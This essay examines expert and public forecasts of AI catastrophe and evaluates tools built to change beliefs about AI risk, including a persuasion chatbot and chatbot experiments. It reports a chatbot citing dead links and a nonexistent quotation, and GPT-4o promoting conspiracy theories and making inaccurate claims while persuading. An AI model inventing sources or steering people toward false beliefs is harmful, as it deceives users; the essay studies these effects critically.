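Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. But forecasters were mostly right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, which suggests that they misjudged what AI can do, not how quickly the economy responds. Todd, who is a LEAP panelist, also underestimated progress, giving the Millennium question a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He chose which forecasts to compare, and most of them depend on the same underlying progress, so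 they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

One reason he gives also concerns the scale of the answers. On a logarithmic scale, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who thinks of it as a gain of two percentage points will expect the next step to take the score to about 6%. Asking for scores from 0 to 100% makes this mistake easy.

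Panelists have since raised their expectations slightly. Between the first and eighth surveys, about nine months apart, experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Two figures for catastrophe

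In mid-2026, two groups of experts gave very different estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The LEAP experts' median estimate was 0.3% by 2030, while a study reported in the news in July put the chance at about 20% within five years.

The 20% figure comes from a Delphi study that MIT ran with the University of Queensland in late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact figure as 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The estimate applies to one of 24 risks, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons development.

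| | LEAP | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 10% of the world's population dies within five years | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to things such as democracy or privacy |
| Period | To the end of 2030 | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Assumption | None | No new measures against AI risks |
| Form of the answer | One probability | 100% divided among five levels of harm |
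| Summary | Median | Mean |
| Result | 0.3% | 21.5% |

The definitions explain most of the gap. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. An event could also count in that study without killing anyone, if it caused enough financial loss. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so five years at that rate would exceed the study's $100 billion threshold. Not all of those losses involve AI, and the threshold may not cover losses that build up from thousands of small frauds, but the comparison shows how much less harm the study's definition requires.

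LEAP's experts also answered a question much closer to the Delphi study's. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median probability of 62% that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event does occur by then, the experts see a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. The same calculation for superforecasters, who said 70% for 2050, gives about 18%.

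The panel that estimated 0.3% also gave answers that imply a figure close to 20% for a smaller event. The match is partly luck, because LEAP uses a far lower threshold for deaths and leaves out harm to democracy and privacy. But it suggests that the two expert groups' views of AI don't differ by a factor of 70.

The answer format may have raised the Delphi figure. Experts divided their probability among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea would put 20% on each level, which gives an average severity of 3, but the experts' average for this risk was 3.49, so they did not spread their probability evenly. Still, people tend to put a few per cent on every option they are shown, and Hu and Simmons's participants gave probability even to ranges they had just ruled out. In a scenario with sensible precautions, the average expert still gave each of the 24 risks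 more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, including "unequal performance across groups". Some of those experts may have been thinking of severe damage to civil rights, but the format would also keep all 24 estimates from falling close to zero.

Using the mean also raises the figure. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer to the main extinction question was more than three times the median. If the Delphi answers were similarly skewed, the median expert's probability could be well below 21.5%.

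Samples and assumptions probably matter less here. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the Delphi panel as researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists from 37 countries. Many work on AI risk, which may make them more worried than LEAP's economists and computer scientists. But LEAP has found only small differences between its own types of experts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of catastrophe from AI by 2030 at 0.01%, so other groups have also given low estimates for the event LEAP defined.

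LEAP's figure depends on assumptions about AI progress. The median expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which fits its figures for 2050 (1% and 5%) and 2100 (2% and 10%), but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. AI has advanced faster than the panel expected, so for a reader who thinks the rapid scenario is coming true, 1% is a better estimate than 0.3%, though still far below 20%.

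Saeri and colleagues write that their values summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also warn that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when answering, and that the levels may not be equivalent across those kinds. Small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%, so they treat 10% as a convenient reference point. MIT's summary page relies on that figure more heavily, arguing that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most risk management frameworks.

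News coverage left out most of these warnings. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions", leaving out the $100 billion alternative. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) gave the full definition below its headline, but the headline stated that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. That turns an average probability into a share of people, the reverse of the LEAP mistake. An average of 21.5% could come from 272 experts all answering 21.5%, or from about a fifth of them being nearly certain and the rest thinking it very unlikely.

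### Questions to ask of a new number

LEAP's expert panel estimated a 62% chance of a major AI disaster by 2050. The smallest event that would count is one that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, so a plane crash caused by faulty AI could qualify. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, so readers can infer very little from the estimate about the risk of human extinction.

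The next step is to check the date and any conditions. A probability for an event by 2050 covers 24 years, and the panel's estimate up to 2031 is only about 16%. Some figures are also conditional on governments taking no new measures or on rapid AI progress, so it would be wrong to quote them as plain forecasts.

Readers should also check whether respondents gave a percentage, odds or a year, or divided 100% among boxes, and whether the researchers tried another response format. When researchers did, the median extinction estimate changed by anything from almost nothing to a factor of 600,000. If they tried only one format, it is safer to compare the figure with others collected in the same format than to treat it as a measurement. The original report should also show whether the number is a median, a mean or a share of respondents.

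Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. On LEAP's harm question, the public's median was 35% and the superforecasters' was 70%, so the headline figure would differ by group. It also helps to know how many of those invited took part and whether the group has made forecasts on related questions that have since resolved. LEAP's experts have made such forecasts, and they underestimated progress in AI capabilities.

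The harm question may eventually add to that record, though a single result can't show whether 16% was a good estimate. LEAP also collects forecasts of yearly cybercrime losses, which can be checked much sooner. The median expert expects losses reported to the FBI to total $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

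## Tools and events meant to change beliefs about AI risk

The LEAP panel tries to record what people believe about AI without changing it. Other projects try to change those beliefs by showing people an argument, a talk or a chatbot that makes the case for AI risk. Their organisers usually judge them by how far people's estimates move, so for each project it matters whether anyone also checked the accuracy of those estimates.

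### Showing people one argument

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) collects short versions of the main arguments. Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, and Nathan Young were curious whether the arguments they found weak would also fail to convince the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how they tested this on about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people.

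Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, is to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the risk again. Their initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. People who clicked on a range gave much lower estimates than those who typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look normal.

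The arguments did not change most people's estimates. In the largest round, 20% (roughly 100 people) raised their estimate, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If each of the 175 people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time.

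Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as very fast change or catastrophic new tools, raised estimates most, followed by arguments about AI as a rival agent. But only about 45 people read each argument, and in each group roughly nine raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so much of this ranking could be noise.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. Its heading introduced an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only a claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it came third from last at raising estimates. Grace saw this as evidence against the idea that the public can distinguish arguments from noise. The result may be less damaging than that, because all eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, so third place means little, and some readers may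 have rated the control highly because its claim about music is plausible.

The argument from expert opinion, which was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", did worst. One reader suggested that people who had started well above 5% moved towards it. This may have been anchoring, or it may have been sensible, since someone who says 24% has a reason to lower their estimate after learning that specialists say 5%. If the aim was to raise people's estimates, the argument would count as a failure even if it helped them in this way.

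In the first round, the page also listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The direction of the shift therefore depended on whether the page included counterarguments, and neither version shows which direction was right. Grace calls the project a "small and scrappy poll" without careful analysis or error checking.

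Specialists' beliefs also changed little. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the differences were not significant. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the study would have missed a modest effect.

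Field also found that the researchers who knew least about AI safety were the least worried, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. If so, reading about the subject should reduce scepticism, though a single short passage is a weak test of that. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the field's vocabulary.

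### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, who had disputed Carlsmith's premises, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone if anyone built it. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end.

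*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an event attended by about 180 people. A survey was answered by 129 people beforehand, and 89 answered it both before and after. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the study records as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Of the others, 29 went up and 6 went down.

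| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have moved most because the event taught them something the others had already heard, or because newcomers are easier to sway. The fall among experts comes from two people.

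The share of people who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and people whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence (correlation 0.29). The study interprets this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about them. But confidence can rise without accuracy improving, as it did in the sports and clinical experiments, and none of the survey's questions had a right answer, so accuracy couldn't be checked.

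The study's audience was self-selected, and there was no comparison group that took the survey before and after a different lecture. Forty people answered before the talk but not after it, and nobody knows whether they were unconvinced. Some of those who stayed may have felt expected to give a higher number, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study. That gives no reason to doubt the counts, but Soares had a stake in how to interpret them.

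Whether the evening improved anyone's judgment depends on the size of the risk, so people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about whether the event worked. Moving from 50% to 70% improves the expected Brier score only if the real probability is above 60%. The median listener moved closer to the 77% that Soares gave in his exchange with Carlsmith, and further from the 20% at which the worried group ended in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project. The "unimpeded" condition in the Harvard question should raise anyone's answer somewhat.

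### A chatbot that argues for the risk

*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) introduced a chatbot meant to convince people that AI threatens human existence, which the title calls "x-risk-pilling". Visitors type a question or a reason for thinking that AI won't kill everyone, and the chatbot argues back. In a forum profile, MikhailSamin describes the wider project's aim as "producing a correct understanding" of the danger and reports results such as a cost of $0.10 per click on an advertisement.

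After a message, the chatbot asks how helpful it was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". At launch there were 24 ratings, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46, apparently out of 10.

These ratings show that some visitors found the answers worthwhile. They can't show how many people changed their minds, because the low end of the scale measures helpfulness and the high end measures persuasion, so a 5 could mean either. A zero is also ambiguous, and one came from somebody who already agreed. The chatbot doesn't record what visitors believed beforehand. The most important problem, and the one that worries MikhailSamin most, is that people who rate a message may differ from those who leave. Even a perfect score would measure only agreement. A different group, which makes articles and videos about AI risk, asks people before and after to list the three likeliest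 causes of human extinction. It counts people as converted if AI enters their list or moves up it. This is a better measure of change, but it counts only people who come to rank AI higher.

titotal, who had taken apart the *AI 2027* model, tested the chatbot and got a list of dead links, along with a 69% figure and a quotation that did not exist in the paper it cited. MikhailSamin replied that the page warns about invented links, that most conversations concern arguments and not surveys, and that the chatbot had told titotal plainly that most researchers do not expect extinction. All of that can be true and still leave a visitor unable to tell which of its facts are real.

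Another reader, Ian Turner, asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. MikhailSamin answered that the chatbot works because its arguments are valid. He also said he keeps its instructions private because someone could alter them to make it argue for anything. The second answer weakens the first, because if altered instructions would work equally well for a false claim, persuading people is not a sign that a claim is true.

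Experiments with other chatbots suggest that Turner was right to worry. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. According to fact-checking, about nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief in three experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 2,724 participants in total.

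| Version of the chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the chatbot was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. In the first experiment, people who heard it argue for the theory also rated its arguments as stronger and its information as newer than people who heard it argue against the theory did. So high ratings would have been a poor guide to which conversations had helped.

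The instruction cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds and left the correcting effect almost intact. That partly supports MikhailSamin, since a tool that sticks to accurate claims does favour the truth. But belief in the theories still rose, because a chatbot can choose true facts that support a false conclusion and leave out the rest. Costello and colleagues also found that people believed the theories less than at the start once a second conversation had corrected the false claims, and that one newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories.

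Making a chatbot more persuasive can make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, with control groups that had no persuasive conversation. Telling the models to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies and moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. Under that strategy, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The errors seem to have been a by-product, because telling one model to make things up made it less accurate but no more persuasive. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

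### Climate simulators and the check they have

People have also built tools to change beliefs about climate change, where the science behind the tools is much easier to check. The computer model C-ROADS takes about a second to project temperatures, sea levels and other effects from countries' emissions. In *World Climate*, the role-play built around it, participants act as delegations to United Nations climate talks. Each delegation decides when its emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall and how fast, how much forest to protect or plant, and how much to pay into a climate fund or ask from it. A facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, and everyone sees the projected warming.

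In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) report that pledges in the first round of negotiation always fall short of the goal of keeping warming under 2 °C. They often lead to about 3.3 °C, and participants ask why. The usual reason is a mistake about how carbon dioxide accumulates. Emissions are about twice what oceans and plants absorb, so the amount in the atmosphere keeps rising even if emissions hold steady, just as a bathtub keeps filling when the tap adds ten litres a minute and the drain removes five. The delegations then negotiate again.

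The study covered 39 sessions with 2,042 participants in eight countries, of whom 42% gave usable answers before and after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Understands how carbon dioxide accumulates | 33% | 50% |
| Knows that people are the main cause of climate change | 74% | 85% |
| Sense of urgency (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Hope (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Intention to act (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.85 |

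The questions in the top two rows have right answers, so they measure accuracy. The others measure feelings and plans. Intention to act rose among people whose urgency and hope rose, but it was not significantly linked to gains in knowledge. Rooney-Varga and colleagues see this as evidence that information alone does not motivate people. The finding also means that a rise in intention is weak evidence that a tool improved people's understanding.

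These studies share some of the Harvard study's weaknesses. They had no comparison group, and some of the researchers had helped develop the simulator. But 44% of the participants had to take part for a course unrelated to climate change, and they gained about as much as the volunteers. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets also gained at least as much as those who favoured it. So self-selection is a smaller worry than in the Harvard study.

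En-ROADS, a related simulator, lets users try dozens of policies, such as a carbon price or electric transport. Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers*, surveyed people in government, business and non-profits before and after they used it. Climate Interactive's *New Research* (2026), a summary by the organisation that helped build the tool, reports gains in knowledge and engagement among nearly 1,000 participants. Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) reports that more than 1,200 people played a role-play based on En-ROADS, and that many of them took real climate action and attributed it to the experience. People can be wrong about why they did something, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who hadn't played.

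A randomised experiment without the role-play found much less. Students at a German distance-learning university spent eight minutes with either En-ROADS or two screenshots from it, and 249 of them gave usable answers. Using the simulator changed their views on which measures work, but not their concern about climate change or their motivation to act. Simulator users also felt better able to tell good climate policies from bad ones. But they more often chose removing carbon dioxide from the air as the most influential measure, which the researchers considered a mistake, so part of their added confidence was probably unjustified.

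Researchers could call that answer a mistake because they had evidence from outside the experiment. C-ROADS closely reproduces climate records since 1850 and matches the projections of much larger climate models up to 2100. Users can also change uncertain inputs, such as how strongly the planet warms in response to carbon dioxide. It is harder to check projections of the future, and harder still to check how En-ROADS predicts economies will respond to policies. Still, someone who doubts that a simulation has moved people in the right direction can compare its physics with more than a century of measurements. An argument that AI will take control can't be checked this way, because there are no past takeovers to compare it with.

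### When changing minds improves judgment

People who build these tools can reasonably say that persuasion and good judgment often go together. A teacher who explains why carbon dioxide accumulates changes students' beliefs and leaves them knowing more. Conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories did the same. Many people have never thought about AI risk, so their first answer may be little more than a guess, and someone with a well-supported view has good reason to share it. Waiting for proof has its own risk, since a warning about extinction is useless after the event. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, so their past errors don't justify complacency.

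A project that measures success by how many people raise their estimates of AI risk will keep whatever raises them, including invented statistics, and drop whatever lowers them, including useful counterarguments and accurate reports of what experts think. This process does not select for accuracy. The same is true of a campaign that aims to reassure people about AI. A tool's makers may be right about the risk, but the tool's success at changing people's estimates is not evidence that they are.

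Supporters and critics of a tool could agree on an experiment in advance. Researchers would randomly assign people to use the tool, use an equally good version that argues the opposite, or have a conversation about something else. Afterwards everyone would answer factual questions about AI, make forecasts about AI that can be checked within a year, and say how sure they are. If the tool improves judgment, its users should know more than the group that discussed something else and get better Brier scores on their forecasts. If it only persuades, they will give higher estimates with more confidence but do no better on the factual questions or forecasts.

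The researchers would also test the tool's method on claims already known to be true or false, and have it argue for both kinds, as Costello and colleagues did. Suppose it convinces 60 of 100 users when the claim is true and 50 of 100 when it is false. A user who starts at 50% confidence and is convinced should then move only to about 55%. If the tool convinces only 10 of 100 users when the claim is false, she should move to about 86%. Few persuaders publish this comparison, although it is the figure listeners need most.

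Someone suggested that MikhailSamin survey about 300 paid participants, and he said he would look into it. A sample that size could detect shifts as large as those in the conspiracy experiments, but detecting small improvements in accuracy would require many more people.

The experiment could reliably expose a tool that changes people's beliefs without informing them, but even a good result would not show that 70% is a better estimate of the risk than 50%. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate worked because the model could mostly tell true claims about past events from false ones. No model or person can do that for claims about an AI catastrophe in 2070, so a chatbot could get every checkable fact right and still lead its users to the wrong probability.
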